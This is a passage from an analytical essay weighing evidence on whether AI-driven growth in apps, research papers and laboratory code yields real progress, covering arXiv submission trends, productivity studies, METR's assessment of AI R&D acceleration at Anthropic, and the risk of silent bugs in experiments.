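But the formula doesn't prove that bottlenecks are the cause. The researchers chose its numbers to match the autocomplete results, so its fit to those results is unsurprising. Waste could produce the same pattern. If developers discarded half their additional commits and used the other half to repair earlier mistakes, commits would rise but releases wouldn't, even with plenty of reviewers. The researchers had no direct measure of quality to separate the two explanations.

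The app stores offer some evidence of waste. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Many of the additional apps evidently attracted very few users. Some may be poor, and others may be good but hard to find among so many.

Demirer and colleagues also argue that the new apps didn't give people a better choice, since apps that suited someone's needs would have attracted at least a small audience. The falling share alone doesn't show this. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that gets ten ratings drops from 21% to 14%, a third more apps still get ten ratings. Their users may have switched from apps they liked less, which would leave total use unchanged.

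Total use is a demanding test because people don't have twice as much time for apps when developers publish twice as many. It also leaves out improvements to existing apps, software that companies write for themselves, and the value of a small program to the person who made it. Flat use of new apps is good evidence that the increase in code hasn't produced a matching increase in popular products, but weak evidence that the code is worthless.

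Delay could also explain part of the gap. Releases rose gradually after developers adopted agents, and a new app may need several rounds of improvement before it finds an audience. Three months is a short time for that, and the app data end in spring 2026. A longer study would allow more time for useful software to find users, but its results could also look worse, because hidden faults and technical debt might by then have slowed the developers down.

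Bottlenecks probably explain much of the gap between commits and releases, since reviewers elsewhere also report that they can't keep up. How much of the additional code is waste remains unknown. More reviewers or better review tools would help good code reach users sooner, but they would do little for an app that nobody wants.

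## Whether more research papers mean more findings

Developers now publish far more apps, but people use new apps no more than before. Science may likewise produce more papers without more findings. In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could slow discovery even if it helps the individual scientists who use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the number of papers has grown much faster than scientific progress. AI makes papers easier to produce, so the number will rise further. But a finding contributes to progress only if other scientists notice it, and a false one does harm until someone corrects it. Noticing findings and correcting false ones both take time that scientists don't have to spare. Narayanan and Kapoor compare producing papers faster to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the queue.

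### Whether progress has slowed

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the number of papers published per year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, which means it doubled roughly every 13 years. Nobody can count progress this way, so Narayanan and Kapoor rely on five indirect measures.

Park and colleagues call a paper disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. The share of disruptive papers has fallen, but the number of disruptive papers has stayed about the same. Changes in citation habits may explain part of the fall. The measure also misses some obvious breakthroughs, such as the paper on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. A second measure, the number of different phrases in paper titles, grew until the early 2000s and has stagnated since.

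Two other measures use Nobel Prizes. Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to compare prize-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and the later ones seemed no more important than the earlier ones. Clancy found that the share of prize-winning discoveries published in the preceding 20 years fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. Great discoveries may have become rarer, but the share could also fall if more discoveries deserved a prize, because committees can honour only a few each year and the others would have to wait longer.

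Bloom and colleagues compared the number of researchers with the rate of improvement in computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy. The number of researchers grew exponentially while the rate stayed level or fell, so each researcher contributed less.

By these measures, science seems to make less progress per paper and per researcher than it used to. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the trend in total progress is less clear. If a field goes from publishing 1,000 papers a year with ten breakthroughs to 4,000 papers with ten breakthroughs, most of the additional papers weren't worth the effort, but discovery hasn't slowed. AI could similarly lower the number of breakthroughs per paper without delaying any breakthroughs.

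AI can slow science only if the additional papers get in the way of good ones. Chu and Evans, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, found signs of this in citations. When a field publishes very many papers, citations concentrate on those that are already well known, and new papers rarely become well known. Universities add to the problem by judging researchers on how much they publish, which makes a safe project more attractive than a risky idea that may yield one paper after years of work.

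Another explanation is that scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this explains much, because new fields keep opening with their own easy discoveries. If they are wrong, the past growth in papers did less damage than they think, and further growth may also do less.

### How slowly science corrects mistakes

Scientists have much less reason to look for mistakes in published work than a software company has to repair a broken product. Peer reviewers rarely examine the code behind a paper, and often they can't because it isn't available. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data and code, which found that 93% never did.

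They also report that misuse of machine learning led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Another review of over 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19 found that methodological flaws kept all of them from producing a clinically useful tool.

This is good evidence that mistakes can spread through a field before anyone notices. It is weaker evidence about chatbots and agents, because most of these errors come from people misusing older methods. Newer AI tools could add mistakes but could also find them. Two projects that Narayanan and Kapoor mention, Black Spatula and YesNoError, already use AI to look for errors in papers.

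### How much AI adds to the number of papers

Many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, on the website arXiv. In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, almost twice as many as two years earlier, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), the site's announcement of a new limit on submissions.

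Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, examined whether AI caused the increase. He fitted a trend to the monthly counts from January 2022 to November 2025 and compared it with later counts. An AI agent did most of the analysis and the first draft in under four hours.

| Papers on arXiv | Yearly growth on the 2022–2025 trend | January to September 2026, compared with a year earlier | December 2025 to September 2026, compared with the trend |
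|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 47% | +43% | 5% below |
| All computer science | 24% | +33% | 6% above |
| Everything outside computer science | 8% | +28% | 17% above |
| Mathematics | 7% | +44% | 27% above |
| Quantitative biology | 14% | −3% | 12% below |

Chatbots were widely available from late 2022, but outside computer science the number of papers kept growing at its usual rate for three more years. It jumped around the start of 2026, soon after companies released agents that could work on their own for long periods. The increase was largest in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk. In particle physics, for example, growth in theoretical papers rose from 4% to 22% a year, while growth in experimental papers fell from 14% to 11%.

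AI agents probably caused much of the jump, given its timing and the differences between fields. But in the only survey Contaldi found, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular coding agent. He suspects the jump depends on how well AI can do a field's main work, rather than on how many people use a particular product. His counts don't show which papers involved AI or whether the papers are any good.

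The number of AI papers was already growing by nearly half each year before the new agents arrived, and that growth didn't speed up afterwards. Much of it is probably due to people moving into the field. The Insider (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's AI section rose more than sixfold in two years, whereas Contaldi's growth rates imply about a doubling. Contaldi also counts papers that list AI only as a secondary subject, which may explain the difference.

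### Whether researchers publish more once they use AI

The largest study of individual researchers, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), covers 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for the social sciences and law). Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared the wording with the originals. They used the differences to flag later abstracts that AI had probably helped to write, and counted an author as an AI user from the month of their first flagged abstract. They left out the core fields of AI research so that the boom there wouldn't distort the results.

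After that month, AI users posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who hadn't started using AI.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) object in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this way of dating AI use can produce an apparent increase in output when there was no real one. Suppose the detector flagged 15% of abstracts at random. An author would have a 15% chance of a flag in a month with one paper and a 39% chance in a month with three. The month before the first flag can't contain a flagged paper, so it tends to be one in which the author posted little. Later months are ordinary, so they look productive by comparison.

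To test this, Renault and colleagues repeated the arXiv analysis with flags that had nothing to do with AI. Their reconstruction of the original study gave an average increase of about 43%. When they instead flagged abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find", they got about 45%, and random flags gave 35%. They claim only that the original comparison can't show an effect of AI, not that there is none.

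In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), Kusumegi and colleagues accept that the distortion exists but argue that it is too small to explain the whole increase. The increase they found was still about 13% larger than the one produced by random flags set at the detector's own rate. In another test, they identified AI users by their papers from 2023 and compared the same people's output in early 2022 and early 2024. Output rose by 17%, or by 25% with a stricter definition of AI use. A third test, designed to give a low estimate, found an increase of about 7%.

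These estimates are more believable than the original 36%, but they don't show that AI caused the difference. Ambitious researchers may both publish more and adopt new tools sooner. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found more signs of AI use in papers whose first authors posted preprints often, which could be true whether AI or ambition explains the difference.

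A modest increase would also be compatible with Contaldi's finding that chatbots had no visible effect outside computer science. If a fifth of authors used AI and wrote 15% more papers, the total would rise by only 3%, which could easily go unnoticed. The data end in June 2024, so all of these estimates are weak evidence about current agents.

### When good writing no longer points to good research

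Reviewers and readers often take careful writing as a sign of careful research. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still is one by measuring how complex the writing in each preprint was, based on sentence and word length, and checking whether a journal or conference had published it by June 2024.

More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. The criticism of how the study dated AI use doesn't affect this result, which comes from comparing papers rather than tracking an author's output over time.

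The result may partly reflect reviewers' taste, since some may dislike prose that sounds like a chatbot. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality. But the finding fits what Lamb saw at DataFusion, where a polished pull request was no longer evidence that anyone had put work into it.

Reviewers who can no longer judge a paper by its writing may turn to the author's reputation or university instead. That would put unknown researchers at a disadvantage, as newcomers to a busy open-source project are.

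### Reviews written by AI

In 2024, ICLR's 7,243 submissions received about 28,000 reviews, or nearly four each. At that rate, twice as many submissions would need another 28,000 reviews. Some reviewers now have AI write their reviews. Contaldi cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews at a major machine-learning conference in late 2025 were entirely AI-written.

The estimate depends on how often the detector mistakes a human review for an AI one, and Contaldi doesn't give that rate. If the detector caught every AI review, the true share of AI reviews would be about 17% if that rate were 5%, and about 12% if it were 10%. Contaldi doesn't use such detectors in his own analysis because he considers their accuracy uncertain, and he cites research that found them biased against non-native English speakers.

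Even an accurate detector wouldn't show how much thought went into a review. One reviewer may read a paper closely and ask AI to turn their notes into a report, while another may upload the paper without opening it. The second reviewer adds little that the author couldn't have got from the same AI. If AI also wrote the paper, it may miss the same mistakes when reviewing it.

### Invented references and arXiv's new rules

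AI models sometimes invent references to papers that don't exist. In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence that they didn't check what AI wrote, such as invented references or leftover chatbot text. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a single offence is enough, although a moderator and a section chair must agree on the evidence and authors can appeal. After the ban, a journal or conference has to accept an author's papers before they can go on arXiv.

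Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale. Looking up one reference is easy, but arXiv receives tens of thousands of papers a month. Authors can also use software to remove invented references without improving the rest of a poor paper. Invented references are a sign of careless authors but don't prove that the main result is wrong, and a paper can be worthless even if all its references are accurate.

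arXiv has also restricted computer science papers that review earlier research or argue for a position. These now need acceptance by a journal or conference first. The Decoder reports that volunteer moderators had faced a surge of review articles that were probably AI-generated and often had little original to offer. arXiv doesn't consider this a new rule, since it never officially accepted such papers and moderators had simply let them through. Ordinary research papers are unaffected.

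Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two new papers a month, including rejected ones. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. According to The Insider, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

The limit may therefore spare the moderators some work, but it probably won't reduce the number of papers much. Contaldi attributes two thirds of the increase in mathematics papers to a larger number of authors. Such a limit could have affected at most 23.5% of mathematics papers in September 2026, because the rest had no author who appeared on more than two papers that month. By 23 October, arXiv had received 14% more papers than in the whole of October 2025. DataFusion's limit on open pull requests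 had the same weakness.

### How more papers can lead to fewer discoveries

A large increase in papers can slow discovery even if the share of good ones stays the same. Suppose a conference receives 200 sound papers and 800 weak ones, and careful reviewers accept 80% of the sound papers and 10% of the weak ones. If submissions double, the same reviewers have half as much time for each paper and might accept 70% of the sound ones and 20% of the weak ones. The table compares this with a case where all the additional papers are weak but the reviewers stay as careful as before.

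| Submissions | Sound papers accepted | Weak papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 200 sound, 800 weak, careful reviewers | 160 | 80 |
| 400 sound, 1,600 weak, hurried reviewers | 280 | 320 |
| 200 sound, 1,800 weak, careful reviewers | 160 | 180 |

On average, a reader has to examine 1.5 accepted papers to find a sound one before either flood, and about 2.1 afterwards. But with the hurried reviewers, the field also gets 120 more sound papers, so readers who can quickly recognise them may still be better off.

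More authors could mean more reviewers, but Contaldi's figures for mathematics suggest that this would only partly offset the rise in papers. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of papers rose by 108% and the number of authors by 64%. If all authors shared the reviewing equally, each would have 27% more to do. Many of the new authors may also have little experience of judging other people's work.

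Good papers also compete for readers, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor think a large increase in papers keeps novel work from catching on. If a field has 50 researchers who each read 200 papers a year, and it publishes 1,000 papers a year, each paper gets ten readers on average. If it publishes 2,000, each gets five. A new idea that needs eight people to take it up before it spreads would then fail, however good it was.

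False results do more damage because other researchers build on them. A student may spend a year extending a false result and then blame their own experiment when it fails. The more papers a field publishes, the less likely it is that anyone has checked a particular one before the student starts.

Even correct results can slow a field down. Narayanan and Kapoor retell a story from the mathematician William Thurston, who as a young man proved many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Others found his write-ups hard to follow, and people advised students to avoid the subject because they thought he was about to complete it. Researchers left, although plenty of interesting questions remained. AI could have the same effect if it solves problems without helping people understand the solutions. This matters most in pure mathematics, where understanding is the goal, and less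 in fields like weather forecasting, where a better forecast is useful even if nobody understands how the model produced it.

### Who gains from AI-written papers

AI can also help readers find work among the growing number of papers. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, while Google's search had no widely used equivalent. Kusumegi and colleagues compared which arXiv papers people opened from the two search engines before and after the change. After it, Bing users opened books 26% more often than the comparison with Google would predict, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. Authors who used AI also cited somewhat newer and less well-known work.

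Cited works were about four and a half months newer and had about 2% less citation impact. These effects are small, but they are evidence against the fear that AI will send everyone to the same famous papers. Reading more widely doesn't protect researchers from weak papers. To do that, AI would have to judge whether a result is right, which is much harder than finding it.

Researchers who write poorly in English may gain the most from AI. In the original study, the output of authors with Asian names at Asian institutions rose by 43% on arXiv and 89% on bioRxiv, compared with 24% on arXiv for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Some of this difference may come from how the study dated AI use, because the distortion this causes grows with the share of an author's abstracts flagged. AI may still help people whose English used to hide the quality of their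 research. If so, some of the additional papers contain findings that would otherwise have reached fewer readers, or none.

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that it discusses AI like the models of July 2025, while the optimists it opposes are talking about much more capable AI. Since then, agents have started to do whole research projects, which adds to the excess of papers. More capable AI would ease this problem only if it also did much of the checking.

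Low-quality papers probably hurt leading AI laboratories less than they hurt universities. If a paper describes a better way to train models, a laboratory can try it on a small model instead of waiting for reviewers. The results that matter most to a laboratory may also come from its own researchers. Testing still takes computing power and staff time, so a laboratory has to choose which papers to take seriously, and that choice is harder when there are many poor ones. Researchers without much computing power depend more on reviewers because they can't test many claims themselves.

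Laboratories also hire people trained at universities, where a long list of papers used to be some evidence of ability. Contaldi concludes that publication counts in the affected fields from after late 2025 are no longer comparable with earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see a possible benefit, since universities may have to stop rewarding researchers for the number of papers they write.

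## From more AI-written code to faster AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Even if the new code were as good as the old, research wouldn't get eight times faster, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

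### How code output relates to research output

A July 2026 note by Kwa, who works at METR, estimates how much Anthropic's additional code speeds up its researchers. It gives the speedup as researcher uplift, where an uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as making every researcher twice as fast at everything.

The simplest version of the estimate uses a standard formula from economics, called Cobb-Douglas. If the amount of code grows by a factor M and all other work stays the same, then

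uplift = M^β,

where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. Eight times the code then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Each doubling of code raises research output by only 41%, because the researchers do no more thinking than before.

The result depends heavily on β, which Kwa says is very uncertain. The same growth in code gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

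### Whether code can replace other work

The simple formula assumes that researchers can substitute code for other work to a moderate degree. Substitution might be much easier than that, for example if researchers can have a program try every setting instead of thinking about which one is best. It might also be almost impossible, if each experiment needs a certain amount of thought however much code is available.

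Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when one kind of work can more easily replace the other. The more general formula is

uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1)),

where g is the factor by which AI raises the amount of code written per hour of coding. As σ approaches 1, this becomes the simple formula. The factor g can differ from M because researchers may now spend more or less of their time coding. Kwa works out which values of g would produce the eightfold output that Anthropic reported.

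| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so they must have become extremely fast at it to produce eight times as much code. They can spend the time they save on other work. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour would explain the same output.

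Kwa finds it reasonable to assume that coding is less than 23 times as fast and still takes up more than 17% of researchers' time. That would put σ at 0.5 or higher. Anthropic could test this by measuring how its researchers divide their time.

The uplift is so stable partly by coincidence, because the effect of σ nearly cancels out when code grows by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to eight. With only four times as much useful code, the uplift would range from about 2.1 at σ = 0.5 to 1.9 at σ = 2. All these results assume that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

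### How much of the additional code is useful

Low-quality code lowers the effective value of M. If half the code that researchers now merge is worthless, the eightfold increase is effectively fourfold, and with β at one half the uplift falls from 2.8 to 2.0. Low-quality code could therefore remove a good part of Anthropic's gain, but seven eighths of the code would have to be worthless for the uplift to fall to 1, which means no gain at all.

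Kwa considers several reasons why new code may be worth less than old code. One is that AI may speed up work on routine code far more than work on code where mistakes are serious. In one of his examples, researchers used to spend half their coding time on each kind, and AI makes them 22.6 times as fast at the routine code but only 2.8 times as fast at the rest. The uplift is then about 2.5, and it ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 across the mixes he finds plausible.

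AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten programmers' code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI as when they could not. Kwa's rough central estimate is that Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which would make the real increase about 4.4-fold. Combining this with the different speed-ups for routine and high-stakes code gives an uplift between 1.8 and 2.1.

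Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this. AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its earlier level, so the switch from human to AI authors can't explain much of the later rise to 5.8 and then 8 times. He has also heard that the newer models aren't much wordier. But he acknowledges that code could become more bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it.

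Some code works but contributes little to research. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the connections between a project's tasks, and code that completely reworks a project's statistics for a single sanity check. People can produce such code with little effort using AI, and wouldn't have written it by hand. They may also write code because it has become more fun.

An October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had made a similar point. Its guess was that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader objected that the quality of Anthropic's merged code would have to have fallen a long way for this to be true, even though developers are responsible for what they submit. This is a strong reason to doubt that most of the code is faulty,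 but a weaker reason to doubt that much of it is unimportant, since a careful developer can merge a well-written tool that hardly anyone needs.

Kwa concludes that AI coding tools alone probably more than double what Anthropic's researchers produce, with a central estimate of about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush thinks the note relies too much on a single number. Rush suggests that AI code could be 1.5 times as long as human code and that about half of it could have very little value. That would leave little more than 2.5 times as much real code and would put the uplift at about 1.6.

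In the formula, bad code is at worst worthless, but in practice it can do harm. Suppose useful code has grown fourfold, but reviewing and debugging bad code takes up a fifth of the time that researchers used to spend on other work. The uplift then falls from 2.0 to about 1.8. But AI may also help with work besides coding. If it raises the output of that work by 30%, Kwa's estimate for the full eightfold increase rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

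### From faster researchers to faster research

Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't double the speed of AI research, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, which multiplies researcher uplift to the power of 0.55 by the growth in computing power to the power of 0.45. The table uses this rule with β set to one half and computing power held constant.

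| Share of merged code that is worthless | Growth in useful code | Researcher uplift | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 times |
| Half | 4 times | 2.0 | 1.5 times |
| Two thirds | 2.7 times | 1.6 | 1.3 times |
| Seven eighths | 1 time | 1.0 | 1 time |

On these assumptions, doubling the speed of research would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5, which in turn would take more than twelve times as much useful code. This helps explain how a laboratory's reports of a huge increase in code and a much smaller increase in research speed can both be true. However, the exponents are rough guesses, and a laboratory whose experiments need little computing power would gain more from faster researchers.

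Research may also be limited by the supply of good ideas. A reader of Kwa's note said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. This is one person's experience with products, not AI research. If the same is true of AI labs, the extra code mostly lets them reject bad ideas sooner.

### What the laboratories say about themselves

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This increase is weak evidence that development got faster. An engineer who spends an hour correcting Claude's code may have saved no time, but Claude still counts as the author of most of it.

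In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them. By October, staff put the figure at about twelve times with the company's best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These answers came from informal polls on the company's chat system. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers them very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

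Anthropic also measures how much of its research and development AI carries out. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as a way to show the public what happens inside AI companies. The scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without any human involvement. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, where AI does at least large parts of it under close direction, and none of the areas measured had reached level 5.

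The 26% figure doesn't imply a large speed-up. As a hypothetical example, if the tasks Claude leads used to take up 26% of everyone's time and now took none, while other tasks took as long as before, staff would get through their work about 1.35 times as fast. In practice, supervising Claude takes time, which reduces the gain, but Claude also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar figures. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran AI agents for 3.1 workdays for each day that a person worked. The median researcher used agents that would cost an outside customer more than $600 a day. These figures measure how much OpenAI uses AI, so an agent that runs all day on something useless adds as much to them as one that makes a discovery.

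OpenAI's figures on human help are more informative. Over about six months, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The help may have been a one-sentence correction or an hour of work, so the figure doesn't show how much time the agents saved. It also leaves out failed tasks, which can take up people's time too. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than its measures of code and experiments.

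Both companies acknowledge that their bottlenecks are shifting. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Both companies want to appear technologically advanced, so their reports of AI's success need more outside confirmation than their admissions that people can't keep up.

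### What OpenAI's public code shows

The research organisation Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It looked at 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI, took the middle estimate, and added up the hours for each contributor on each day.

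In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged more than 24 hours' worth of such work on 8.2% of their working days. No one could do that much by hand in a day. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, but that figure is based on only 101 working days, and the share fell to 0.7% the next quarter. Most of the increase came in 2026. Even in the latest figures, contributors merged less than 12 hours' worth of work on about three quarters of days.

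Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or chosen simpler designs. If an AI tool builds an elaborate feature that would have taken a person 30 hours, the method counts 30 hours even if a three-hour version would have served users just as well. The AI judges were also told to treat every merged change as successful work. For the typical pull request, the highest of their three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Their rankings of the changes by size were much more consistent, so the upward trend is more reliable than the number of hours.

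The analysis shows that some engineers at OpenAI now merge more code than they could have written by hand. It doesn't show how much better Codex became as a result. Engineers who work on a coding product may also benefit more from AI than people who train models.

### Whether AI models are improving faster

A more direct approach is to measure whether a laboratory's models improve faster than they used to. This measure already reflects any slowdown caused by poor code. If Anthropic's staff spent all the time AI saved them on reviewing and repairing AI output, using AI would not make the company's models improve any faster.

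In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (the report on abilities and risks that accompanies a model) said that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of progress. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, later cards gave higher estimates, with a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5.

METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered other evidence, and its best guess was that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in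 speed, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The estimate was higher than that for Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

METR was confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted so long. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. If that means 80% of the additional progress, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

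That is close to the 1.8 in the table for the case where no code is worthless, but it doesn't show that all of Anthropic's code is useful. The two figures refer to different months, and AI also helps with work other than coding. METR's range also includes 1.3, the table's figure for the case where two thirds of the code is worthless.

The estimate also depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

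Outsiders can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. He agreed that AI was making research faster but said it was hard to tell by how much. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), critics have questioned how well METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation.

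Despite these problems, METR's assessment is the best evidence that AI speeds up research at a leading laboratory even after accounting for bad output. It supersedes the April statement about falling well short of a doubling. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic now says it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

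There is less evidence about OpenAI. The blogger therandomarchivist writes in *2027* that OpenAI's system card of 17 November 2026 classifies its model Astra 6.2 as "High" in AI self-improvement. That rating measures what the model can do, not how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

A twofold speed-up also doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that the effect would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He wrote before METR published its assessment, and he called for better data.

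### Why bad code may do less harm in a laboratory

AI laboratories have some advantages over other companies in dealing with bad code, such as having many goals that are easy to measure. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a small training program, which must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude can try many versions and keep only those that pass and are faster, so failed attempts use computing time but hardly any human attention. In May 2025, Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how slow the original program is, and that real training doesn't speed up by the same amount.

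Much experimental code is also short-lived. If a team deletes a program after a week, technical debt has no time to build up. This doesn't apply to the shared software for training models, which many teams use and change for years.

Staff at AI labs also know the tools well and can use the newest models before anyone else. Many people at Anthropic believe that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, although not everyone agrees.

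Some faults are easy to notice and their fixes are easy to check, and AI can help repair them. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and little else. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

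### Silent bugs in experiments

A silent bug produces wrong results without crashing the program. Suppose a researcher tests a new way to train a model, and a mistake in the code puts some of the test questions into the training data. The model scores higher because it has seen the answers. The researcher concludes that the new method works, and the laboratory may use it in a much larger training run. The laboratory may never discover the mistake, because there are no customers to complain.

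The harm from a bug depends on the size of the decision based on the result. Suppose AI saves 12 hours of work per experiment but raises the chance of a silent bug by three percentage points. Using AI then saves time overall as long as a bug wastes less than 400 hours on average. A bug in a small experiment might waste 20 hours of someone's time, so the laboratory gains a lot by using AI and checking little. If 20 people plan their next month around the result, a bug could waste more than 3,000 hours of work as well as the computing power. The same AI tool can therefore be too risky for large training runs without additional checks.

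Silent bugs also become more of a problem when most ideas fail. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas, five of which work, and its experiments detect all five. If bugs make 5% of the other 95 look successful, that adds about five false successes, and about half of the promising results are wrong. If AI makes experiments cheaper, the laboratory might test 1,000 ideas. If the additional ideas are less promising on average, a larger share of the apparent successes will be false.

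The usual remedy is to repeat promising experiments. If someone writes the code for the second test independently, with the same 5% risk, only about one false success in 20 will pass again. Repeating ten experiments out of 100 takes much less work than carefully checking all 100. But the method works less well if the same AI model writes both versions, since it may make the same mistake twice.

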